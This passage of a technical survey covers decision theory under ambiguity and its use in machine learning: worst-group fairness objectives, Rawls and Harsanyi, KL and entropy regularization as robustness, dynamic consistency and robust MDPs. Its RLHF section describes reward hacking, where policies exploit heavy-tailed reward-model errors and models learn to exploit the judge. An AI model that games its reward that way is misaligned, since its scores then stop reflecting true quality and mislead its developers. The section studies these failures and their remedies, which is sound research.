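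The worst-group objective has the same feature. Suppose a new predictor, Q, loses 5 on common scans and 5.9 on rare ones. The objective ranks Q above F because Q lowers the loss for each patient with a rare condition by 0.1, even though it raises the loss for every other patient by 4. A hospital can give patients with rare conditions more weight without ranking Q above F. If it treated a change in their losses as three times as important as the same change for anyone else, it would still choose G over F, but it would reject Q.

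Harsanyi also argues that no one can avoid using probabilities. He says that someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were practically certain. That may describe a single choice, but it doesn't fit pairs of choices like those Ellsberg's subjects made. Harsanyi can rule out such pairs only by relying on the axioms they violate.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and defends the first independently of the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later said that the rule alone could not justify the difference principle. The rule is reasonable when every alternative but one carries grave risks. But one alternative to the difference principle is a society that guarantees basic liberties, fair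 opportunities and a decent minimum income, and then maximizes average utility. People could accept the worst position in such a society, so the argument for using the rule no longer applies. Rawls's main argument against this kind of society is reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off.

Moehler (2018) concludes in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two men disagree about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake in decision theory. Harsanyi's text supports this, because he says the equal probabilities can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On that interpretation, the probabilities are not beliefs, so ambiguity cannot count against them.

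Even someone who accepts the difference principle can't apply it directly to a predictor. Rawls meant it for a society's basic economic institutions, and his least advantaged are the people with the lowest income and prospects, not those for whom a model makes the most errors. He left care for illness and disability to other principles. Giving priority to patients with rare conditions therefore requires a separate argument.

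### Where the analogy fails

The hospital knows that one patient in ten has a rare condition, so a patient behind the veil who also knows this faces risk but no ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion then gives no reason to depart from minimizing average loss, and even a very ambiguity-averse patient may choose F. Such a patient would choose G only if the loss understated the harm of bad errors, or if the veil also hid the proportions. Rawls does exclude probabilities from the original position, but as part of a view about fairness. Ignorance of the proportions can't justify the worst-group objective for a learner that knows them.

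When the share is uncertain, one decision maker compares its own losses across states, but when the groups are people, the learner has to compare losses between them, so a loss of 6 for one patient has to mean a worse situation than a loss of 2 for another. Harsanyi thinks we can in principle make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's circumstances and with that person's tastes. The worst-group objective requires more of these comparisons than the average does, because it depends on how badly off each group already is. Suppose patients with common conditions are all worse off by 5 for reasons unrelated to the predictor. Like the cost of the follow-up visits, this extra loss switches the worst-case choice from G to F, but it can't change a choice based on averages.

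Training loss is often a poor measure of how well a model serves people. Minority users in the autocomplete study were more satisfied than we would expect from the training loss, apparently because they valued help with slang more than help with common words. Noisy labels can also give a group a high loss that no model could reduce, which is one reason to use regret instead.

A different problem arises when a model can help one group without affecting another. Suppose predictor N has a loss of 1 on common scans and 2 on rare ones. N does at least as well as G on every scan, so a hospital that is unsure only about the share of each kind of scan has no reason to prefer G. But G is perfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's definition, because it gives both groups the same loss. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, argue against equalizing losses because it can harm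 some people without helping anyone. They point out that a model with the lowest worst-group loss never gives any group a higher loss than the best equal-loss model does.

The worst-group objective doesn't settle the choice either, because N and G both have a worst-group loss of 2. Diana and colleagues break such ties by minimizing the overall loss subject to a limit on every group's loss. They also let the user relax the limit, since a small increase in the worst group's loss may allow a large reduction in the overall loss. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) can similarly pick the most accurate model among those that maximize the lowest group accuracy.

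Restricting the weights makes the objective less extreme but doesn't settle whether it is about uncertainty or fairness. *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* (Mongin and Pivato, 2021) extends Rawls's criterion to the lowest of several weighted averages, which has the same form as maxmin expected utility. A hospital that gives rare patients a total weight between 0.05 and 0.3 scores F at 2.5, whether the range represents how much priority those patients might deserve or what share of patients they might be.

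### What evidence can change

Suppose the hospital counts scans at every site that will use the model and finds that the rare share never exceeds 0.15. F then has the lower expected loss at every site, so a hospital that chose G to guard against a different mix should now choose F. It has even less reason to choose Q, which has a lower expected loss than F only when more than 97% of scans are rare. But a hospital that chose G for the sake of patients with rare conditions has the same reason as before, because F's loss on those patients is still 6.

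The fairness argument depends on other facts, such as how much harm a loss of 6 does and whether one predictor has to serve everyone. If staff can tell the two kinds of scan apart in advance, they can avoid the conflict by using F for common scans and G for rare ones. Diana and colleagues note that this option is often unavailable in credit and insurance, where the law may forbid models from using protected attributes.

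Some findings matter for both uncertainty and fairness. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied models that output a set of labels meant to contain the true one at a stated rate. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the true label for 89% of test images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Overall coverage would fall toward 51% if that group became more common, and people in such a group would already be getting unreliable answers. Using a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap under every training method they tried. Calibrating each group separately is therefore worth trying before changing the training objective.

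An accurate count of the groups can still mislead, because the model may affect who uses it. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and let users leave in proportion to the model's errors. Under repeated ERM, small random differences grew until almost nobody from one group remained after 500 rounds. Similarly, if a hospital's predictor drove away patients with rare conditions, the hospital would have few rare scans in its records, and F would seem to have been the right choice based on that count.

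## Do entropy and KL regularization make reinforcement learning robust?

Reinforcement learning trains agents whose actions change the data they will see later, as when a hospital's predictor drives patients away. The agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities called the dynamics. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards are losses with the sign reversed, so the worst case is the lowest expected reward.

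Many algorithms charge the agent for departing from a reference policy π₀. For a single decision, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where τ > 0 is the temperature. If π₀ makes all actions equally likely, the KL cost is τ times a constant minus the entropy of π, so the agent in effect earns a bonus for acting randomly. Researchers call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Engineers use it largely to keep an agent exploring, but its policies also tend to cope with disturbances they never met in training.

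### An adversary who changes the rewards

Suppose an imaginary adversary lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ raises it. The adversary may make any change that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\Delta/\tau}\right] \le 1.$$

The upper bound on expected loss that comes with a KL penalty applies here too, with Δ as the loss and π₀ as the reference distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] \le \tau\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\Delta/\tau}\right] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

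The adversary therefore cannot lower the expected reward by more than τ KL(π‖π₀). The change Δ = τ log(π/π₀) satisfies the constraint and lowers it by exactly that much, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \min_\Delta \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta].$$

This is an instance of convex duality, which represents a convex cost as the maximum of linear functions. Here, each linear function corresponds to one reward change. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues derive this result for KL and a wider family of divergences.

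Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy $\pi_0$ is uniform, and τ = 1. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\tau}$.

| Policy | Probability of the first action | Expected reward | KL cost | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Regularized | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

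Against the regularized policy, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620. Both rewards are then 0.620, so the agent gains nothing by shifting probability between the actions. Because the greedy policy never collects the second reward, the adversary can raise that reward without limit, which allows it to lower the first by almost 0.693.

The constraint is a strange way to describe ignorance, though, because it implies that the average of Δ under π₀ is at most zero. The guarantee therefore applies only if the estimated rewards do not overstate how well the reference policy does. Suppose the hospital assigns each scan to F or G by a regularized policy with τ = 1 and a uniform reference. With expected losses of 1.5 for F and 2 for G, it uses F for 62% of scans. If the share of rare scans rises above 0.1, F does worse and G does no better, so the change lies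 outside the adversary's set at every temperature. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the adversary an extra budget that can cover such changes, but the budget lowers every policy's guarantee equally, so the best policy stays the same. The hospital would still use F for 62% of scans, and if the share of rare scans rose to 0.3, its expected loss would be 2.31, compared with 2 for G, the DRO choice.

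### Who pays the KL cost

With multiplier preferences, nature pays a KL cost for changing the distribution of the world. Here the agent pays it for changing its own policy. In terms of rewards, the closed form of the KL penalty gives the two values:

$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\} = -\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right],$$

$$\max_\pi\left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\right\} = \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\tau}\right].$$

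For rewards of 1 and 0 at even odds, with λ = τ = 1, the multiplier value is 0.380 and the regularized value is 0.620. The multiplier agent fears that the odds are worse than even, while the regularized agent can improve them but incurs a KL penalty for doing so.

If the unknown state of the world is the reward function, the regularized agent ranks its policies by maxmin expected utility and randomizes as a hedge, because the set of reward changes is the same for every policy. Regularization does not make the agent averse to unknown probabilities, because the agent still averages over outcomes with whatever dynamics it believes. The hospital above would use F just as often if F lost 1.5 on every scan, whereas under a KL penalty on the data with λ = 2, the spread between F's losses of 1 and 6 would make it choose G.

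Randomizing can also be justified without an adversary. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider a doctor who does not know which treatment will work and keeps seeing the patient until one does. If the doctor uses the same probabilities at every visit, the expected number of visits is lowest when each treatment's probability is proportional to the square root of its chance of being the right one. A maximum-entropy agent uses these probabilities if its reward for each treatment is half the logarithm of that chance. With chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the doctor should choose the likelier treatment two times in three, for an average of 1.8 visits. But a doctor who remembers which treatment failed would need only 1.2 on average, so the result supports randomizing only for an agent that cannot use its own history.

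### Rewards and dynamics over many steps

The duality extends to long tasks, where the constraint on the adversary applies in each state separately. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate it in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water, until the agent is indifferent. A higher temperature protects against larger changes to the reward but lowers the value the agent can guarantee.

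Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general version for any concave objective that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, including objectives for imitating an expert. They emphasize that the regularized policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's worst-case reward. This is weak support for the regularized policy, because when both actions have a reward of 0.620, every policy is optimal, including the greedy one. As with the least favorable share, a Bayesian who believed in the worst-case reward would have no reason to randomize.

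The guarantee also depends on a constant that does not affect training. In the two-action example, replacing the KL cost with an entropy bonus adds log 2 to every policy's score. The best policy stays the same, but its value becomes 1.313, which is higher than either action's reward. The corresponding adversary must raise both rewards, so the original rewards are not among those it can choose. Brekelmans and colleagues trace several odd conclusions in earlier work to this constant, including the claim that more regularization could mean less robustness.

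Changes in dynamics are harder to handle, because they alter which states the agent reaches. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, reduce them to changes in reward. If the total reward R is positive and the dynamics change from p to p̃, then

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[R] \ge \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log R + \log\frac{\tilde p}{p}\right],$$

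so a change in dynamics acts like a change in the logarithm of the reward. From this they prove that maximum-entropy training gives a lower bound on the worst-case reward over a set of dynamics. To get the bound for a given reward, however, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic one, built from the reward's logarithm and a term for how random the dynamics are. The bound may be loose, and Eysenbach and Levine point out that their set differs from the KL balls that others use, against which the method may not be robust.

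Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem alone. In a simulated peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both nearly always succeeded when the displacement was small, but only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 or 2 centimeters. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. On tasks where the masses of objects changed after training, using a large entropy bonus did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. A further test with adversarial rewards is weaker evidence, because the worst-case reward is r − log π, whose expected total is the maximum-entropy objective itself. The agent trained on that objective was therefore almost bound to do best.

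### Where the guarantee fails

Ashlag and colleagues prove that a penalty or bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics cannot equal a worst case over a set of changed dynamics, if the set also depends only on the policy and the original dynamics. When every action in every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics cannot change the total reward, so the penalty or bonus would have to be zero for every policy, which an entropy bonus is not. This rules out an exact equivalence like the one for rewards, but still allows lower bounds like Eysenbach and Levine's.

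They also prove that for any temperature, CVaR level and amount, there is a task in which entropy regularization worsens the policy's CVaR, its average over the worst cases, by at least that amount. For example, suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.1 and another gives 100 or −100 with equal, known odds. The greedy agent takes the sure 0.1. At τ = 1, the entropy-regularized agent gambles 47.5% of the time, because the two expected rewards are nearly the same, and it loses 100 about 24% of the time. Its average over the worst tenth of cases is −100, and raising the stakes lowers that average without limit. A multiplier agent with λ = 1 would value the gamble at −99.3 and avoid it.

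Rewarding entropy over the states an agent visits protects against different disturbances than rewarding entropy over its actions. Action entropy tends to scatter an agent around one route, while state entropy spreads it over several. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents in an empty maze and then changed the maze. For each method, they used the largest bonus that lowered normal performance by less than 5%. When a large wall blocked part of the maze, agents with the state bonus did much better than agents with only an action bonus. When small obstacles were scattered throughout, both kinds did better than unregularized agents, with the action bonus slightly ahead. However, state entropy is hard to estimate, and its advantage could disappear in a robot-pushing task when each estimate used few trial runs.

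That pushing task is a version of one that Eysenbach and Levine used. In their experiments, action entropy alone was often enough to get the agent around a new obstacle, but Ashlag and colleagues found it much less reliable. The two groups used different training algorithms, and the 5% limit may have ruled out the large bonuses that Eysenbach and Levine considered necessary.

### Robustness to noise

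Some of the evidence for robustness has little to do with the reward adversary. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for two chaotic systems without noise and then added noise to what the controllers observed. For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, the larger the entropy bonus, the less damage the noise did. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, increasing the bonus reduced the damage up to a point and then increased it. The bonus fell to zero after a quarter of training, so every controller finished on the same unregularized objective, and the duality implies nothing about how their final policies should differ. The benefit must have come from how the early bonus changed the course of training. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the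 more robust controllers generally had smaller weights and responded more smoothly to changes in their parameters.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study safety instead of reward. Their agent must never enter certain failure states, such as the bottom of a cliff. Fewer actions are safe near the edge, so a safe policy can have less entropy there, and the agent learns to keep its distance. At higher temperatures it stays farther away and takes longer to reach its goal. In their tests, this distance made the policies safer when action noise was stronger than in training. They also prove that large enough penalties for failure approximate a strict ban as closely as desired.

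They recommend using the mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action. In the two-action example, the mode is the greedy policy, whose worst-case value is only 0.307. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many researchers train with an entropy bonus and then remove the randomness. Doing this loses the guarantee against reward changes. The policy can still keep a safe distance from the cliff, because that distance depends on its route rather than on the randomness.

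### KL penalties in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgments of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, π₀. The reward model is imperfect, so robustness to reward errors is exactly what developers need. Let U be the learned reward and V the true one. The inequality behind the duality gives

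$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{(U-V)/\tau}\right].$$

The last term measures how badly the reward model overrates answers that the earlier version might give. It is finite at high enough temperatures if large errors are exponentially rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential, the term is infinite at every temperature and the bound gives no guarantee.

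Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the problem is real and not just a weakness of the bound. With a heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π₀. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a score of a million to one in a trillion of π₀'s answers. A policy that gives such an answer once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like π₀, raises the average score by 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.00015, even though its other answers are no better.

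Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that fooled the larger model. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality, and light tails in two models are limited evidence about others. Training also might not find the bad policies, since they are only some of the high-scoring ones.

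Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy more for making very rare answers much more common. The order-2 version, $\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0)^2]$, is 4.6 for the policy that gives the million-point answer. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence also limits the expected reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi divergences kept the learned reward closer to a more trusted one than KL did.

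Another remedy is to bring back a penalized adversary. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from a probability distribution over each answer's reward, which could come from several reward models that disagree. An adversary can change this distribution subject to a KL penalty, and the language model keeps its own usual KL penalty. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it −3, while all ten give a second answer 0. The usual method averages the scores and, with a uniform reference and τ = 1, picks the first answer 55% of the time. With an adversary whose penalty coefficient is also 1, the first answer is worth −1.46 and its probability drops to 19%. Hahami and colleagues note that the two KL coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal, although they set them equal for simplicity.

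Some guarantees require no pessimism, but they assume that the errors are bounded. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound how far a learner falls short of the best KL-regularized policy when its reward model cannot be exactly right. Their algorithm must be given the size of the unavoidable error, and it adds a bonus to uncertain actions to learn about them, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent would penalize them.

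Some alternatives to a KL penalty don't keep the model near the earlier one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses gradient regularization to favor solutions where small changes to the language model's parameters barely affect the reward, on the theory that reward models are more accurate there. This method did better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments, including math tasks in which models trained with the KL penalty learned to exploit the judge.

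## Can an agent that plans for the worst case stay consistent over time?

An agent that acts in several steps can make a plan at the start and reconsider it at every step. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan that was best at the start still be best when the agent has to carry it out. An expected-utility maximizer who updates by Bayes' rule always meets this requirement, but an agent with maxmin expected utility may not, as Ellsberg's three-color urn shows.

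### A plan that the agent abandons

The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Winning a bet has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. The probability b of drawing black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance at the start | Lowest chance after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
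| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

At the start, the agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but it prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, which violates the sure-thing principle. If both bets also pay on yellow, the agent therefore plans to bet on black if the ball is not yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), where b is the initial probability of black. This ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent now bets on red because its worst case is better, and so abandons its plan. Tossing a coin to choose the color would guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning, but it would also abandon the plan.

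The plan looked good at the start because it was hedged. Fewer black balls would have meant more yellow ones, so the chance of winning was 2/3 whatever the mix. The announcement rules out yellow, which removes the hedge.

The reversal also depends on consequentialism, meaning here that the agent ignores what its bet would have paid if the ball had been yellow, so the two pairs of bets look identical after the announcement. Siniscalchi (2011) points out in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* that consistency would then require the agent to rank red and black the same way whatever yellow pays, which is an instance of the sure-thing principle. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences must therefore give up either consistency or consequentialism when it expects this announcement.

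### Paying to avoid free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a Bayesian decision-maker's expected utility. It can, however, lower the chance of winning that a maxmin agent can guarantee itself. If yellow pays and the agent has to bet before the announcement, it guarantees itself a 2/3 chance of winning. If it bets afterward, it will choose red, which, judged before the announcement, guarantees only a 1/3 chance. It would therefore give up as much as 1/3 of a unit of utility to avoid the announcement.

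New information can even make the agent less certain no matter what it learns. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes this effect, called dilation, as a uniform loss of precision from conditioning. Suppose the share of rare scans is between 0.1 and 0.6. Someone tosses a fair coin and reads the next scan. They report a match if the coin lands heads and the scan is rare, or if it lands tails and the scan is common, and a mismatch otherwise. Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. A match has a probability of 0.5 whatever the share is, so after a match the probability of heads equals the share, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. After a mismatch, it equals one minus the share, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.9.

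If the agent can choose between a bet on heads and a sure utility of 0.45, it takes the bet before the report and the sure amount after either report. It would therefore give up as much as 0.05 in utility to avoid hearing the report. A Bayesian who put the share at 3/8 would gain from the report by taking the sure amount after a match and betting after a mismatch, for an expected utility of 0.54. The calculation behind dilation is correct, because the report ties the coin to a scan whose odds are unknown. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to the prediction.

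Siniscalchi describes the problem as a trade-off between information and commitment. One of his examples, put in medical terms, is a test for whether a patient has disease A or disease B. Under one candidate distribution, 90% of patients have A and test positive for A, 5% have A but test positive for B, and 5% have B but test positive for A. The other candidate distribution swaps A and B. The test is right 90% of the time under both.

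| Situation | Guaranteed chance of the right treatment |
|---|---|
| No test | 5% |
| Test, with the treatment chosen afterward | 10% |
| Test, with a binding plan to follow it | 90% |

After a result of A, the chance that the patient has A is 95% under the first candidate but zero under the second. The chance of B is at least 5% under either candidate, so an agent that plans for the worst case and doesn't randomize treats for B, despite the result. The test is still useful, but the agent loses most of the test's value by choosing the treatment after seeing the result.

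### Rectangular sets

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both consistency and consequentialism by requiring the set of distributions to be rectangular, meaning that any probabilities it allows for the next announcement can be combined with any conditional probabilities it allows afterward. They prove that, under some further conditions, an agent with maxmin preferences at every stage is consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

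The urn's original set is not rectangular, because b determines both the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow", and when one is high the other is low. The smallest rectangular set that contains it lets each of these probabilities vary independently from 1/3 to 1. The probability of red is their product, so it ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though a third of the balls are known to be red. Under this larger set, the lowest probability of black or yellow is 0, and the lowest probability of red or yellow is 1/3. The agent plans to bet on red and does so, but it no longer prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

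Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because the chance of red is fixed at 1/3 and the proportion of black among the remaining balls can be anything.

Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic for the urn, but find it natural in many economic models, where beliefs concern one step at a time. For example, an agent might think that a quantity rises or falls by one each period, with a probability of rising that lies in a known interval. They also distinguish the distributions an agent considers possible from the set it uses to evaluate plans, so the agent doesn't have to believe that red has a probability of 1/9. But the set used to evaluate plans then no longer describes what the agent knows, and a learner usually justifies an ambiguity set built from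 data as such a description. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* finds the same tension when the agent receives a set of probabilities as information, because consistency may lead it to adopt distributions outside that set.

A KL ball around the distribution of a whole sequence is not rectangular either, although one can build a rectangular set from separate balls for each step. A KL penalty with a fixed λ avoids the conflict for predictors that don't randomize, because it satisfies the sure-thing principle. More generally, *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that an agent who evaluates consumption plans recursively and satisfies a standard monotonicity condition must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same utility in every state doesn't change the agent's attitude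 to ambiguity. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) characterizes when the smooth model allows both consistency and consequentialism, using a condition similar to rectangularity.

Banks face the same problem when they set reserves. Suppose a bank tosses two fair coins, loses 10 if both land tails, and sets its reserve at the CVaR for the worst half of cases, which is the average loss across them. Its initial reserve is 5. After the first toss, it needs 10 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. The CVaR of that future requirement is 10, so the initial reserve is too small by the bank's own standard. *On Representing Claims for Coherent Risk Measures* (Jacka and Berkaoui, 2018) explains that a coherent measure avoids this problem exactly when its set of distributions satisfies Delbaen's m-stability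 condition, which serves the same purpose here as rectangularity, and that measures easily violate this condition.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust version replaces these known dynamics with an ambiguity set. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such problems by dynamic programming, which works backward from later decisions to earlier ones. If c is the cost of an action and γ < 1 discounts the future, the lowest worst-case cost from state s satisfies

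$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\left\{c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}[V(s')]\right\}.$$

The equation takes a separate maximum at each state and action. This is valid when the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the choice of distribution at one state and action doesn't limit the choices at others. Repeatedly applying the right side to any initial guess at V converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

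Choosing the worst case separately for each stage can be too pessimistic when the same unknown quantity affects several stages. Suppose the hospital reads equal numbers of scans on two days and gets no feedback in between. The rare share, p, is between 0.05 and 0.3. On either day the hospital can use a predictor that loses 2.3 on every scan. It can instead use F on the first day, with an expected loss of 1 + 5p, and H on the second, with an expected loss of 2.6 − 2p.

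| Plan | Worst total if the share is the same on both days | Worst total if nature chooses each day's share separately |
|---|---|---|
| F, then H | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Constant predictor on both days | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| F, then the constant predictor | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Dynamic programming with a rectangular set picks the constant predictor on both days. If the share can't change overnight, F followed by H has a lower worst-case total loss, because each has a low loss where the other's is highest. But a hospital that adopts this plan and then reconsiders on the second day, ignoring the first day's losses, will reject H, whose worst expected loss is 2.5. Its worst total is then 4.8, higher than if it had followed either plan.

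Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 how relaxing rectangularity affects optimal policies and their computation. If nature chooses separately for each state but its choices across actions in that state are linked, an optimal policy may have to randomize, though dynamic programming still works for convex uncertainty sets. Without rectangularity, an optimal policy may have to depend on the agent's history, and even computing a given policy's worst-case performance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

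In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Navdeep Kumar and colleagues (2025) study non-rectangular sets that limit the total change in the dynamics across all states, measured by an $L_p$ norm. Each of these sets is a union of rectangular sets, one for each way to divide the total among states and actions. The paper uses this structure to derive algorithms for evaluating a policy.

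Learners face a similar choice when they know the dynamics but minimize a risk measure instead of an average. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) describes applying the measure either recursively at every step or once to the total cost. The recursive version permits dynamic programming directly but measures something different, as with the bank's reserves of 10 and 5. For the total cost, Bäuerle and Glauner first fix an increasing convex function and minimize the expected value of that function applied to the total cost. This is an ordinary decision process once the state also records the cost so far. They then search over the functions.

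### Updates that depend on the plan

An agent can also stay consistent without enlarging the set if it gives up consequentialism. In Hanany and Klibanoff's (2007) *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, the agent applies Bayes' rule only to some of the distributions, chosen so that its original plan remains optimal. When yellow pays nothing, the urn agent's plan is to bet on red, so it keeps the distributions under which red is at least as likely as black. When yellow pays, its plan is to bet on black, so it keeps those under which black is at least as likely as red. It then carries out its plan in both cases.

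The drawback is that beliefs depend on more than evidence. Suppose the agent could also have chosen an option that pays 0.6 if the ball is red or black and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. Its plans wouldn't change. But after the same announcement, "not yellow", it must give red a probability of at least 0.6 if yellow pays nothing and at most 0.4 if yellow pays. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no consistent rule of this kind can ignore which options were available, even if it takes account of the one the agent chose. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for such updates, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to smooth and variational preferences and to models based on regret.

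Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses a different update that also depends on the plan. They designed the theory for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. A hypothesis can therefore be a convex set of distributions that captures only some regularities, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. After observing an event E, it evaluates a continuation f by

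$$\min_{p \in C}\left\{\sum_{s \in E} p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \sum_{s \notin E} p(s)\,u(g(s))\right\},$$

where g is what the agent would have received outside E. Bayes' rule would divide each p(s) by p's probability of E and drop the second sum. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original weights, stores the second sum as a constant attached to p, and rescales all the resulting scores in the same way. If yellow pays in the urn, the constant is 2/3 − b. A bet on black then scores b + 2/3 − b = 2/3, while a bet on red scores 1 − b, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent keeps to its plan.

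This update preserves the agent's entire original ranking of continuations, not just its best plan. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no update can do this in general if it must produce another maxmin preference with the same utility function. Their proof doesn't apply to the infra-Bayesian update because the stored constants and undivided weights take it outside that class. But the update requires the agent to know what it would have received in circumstances that never arose.

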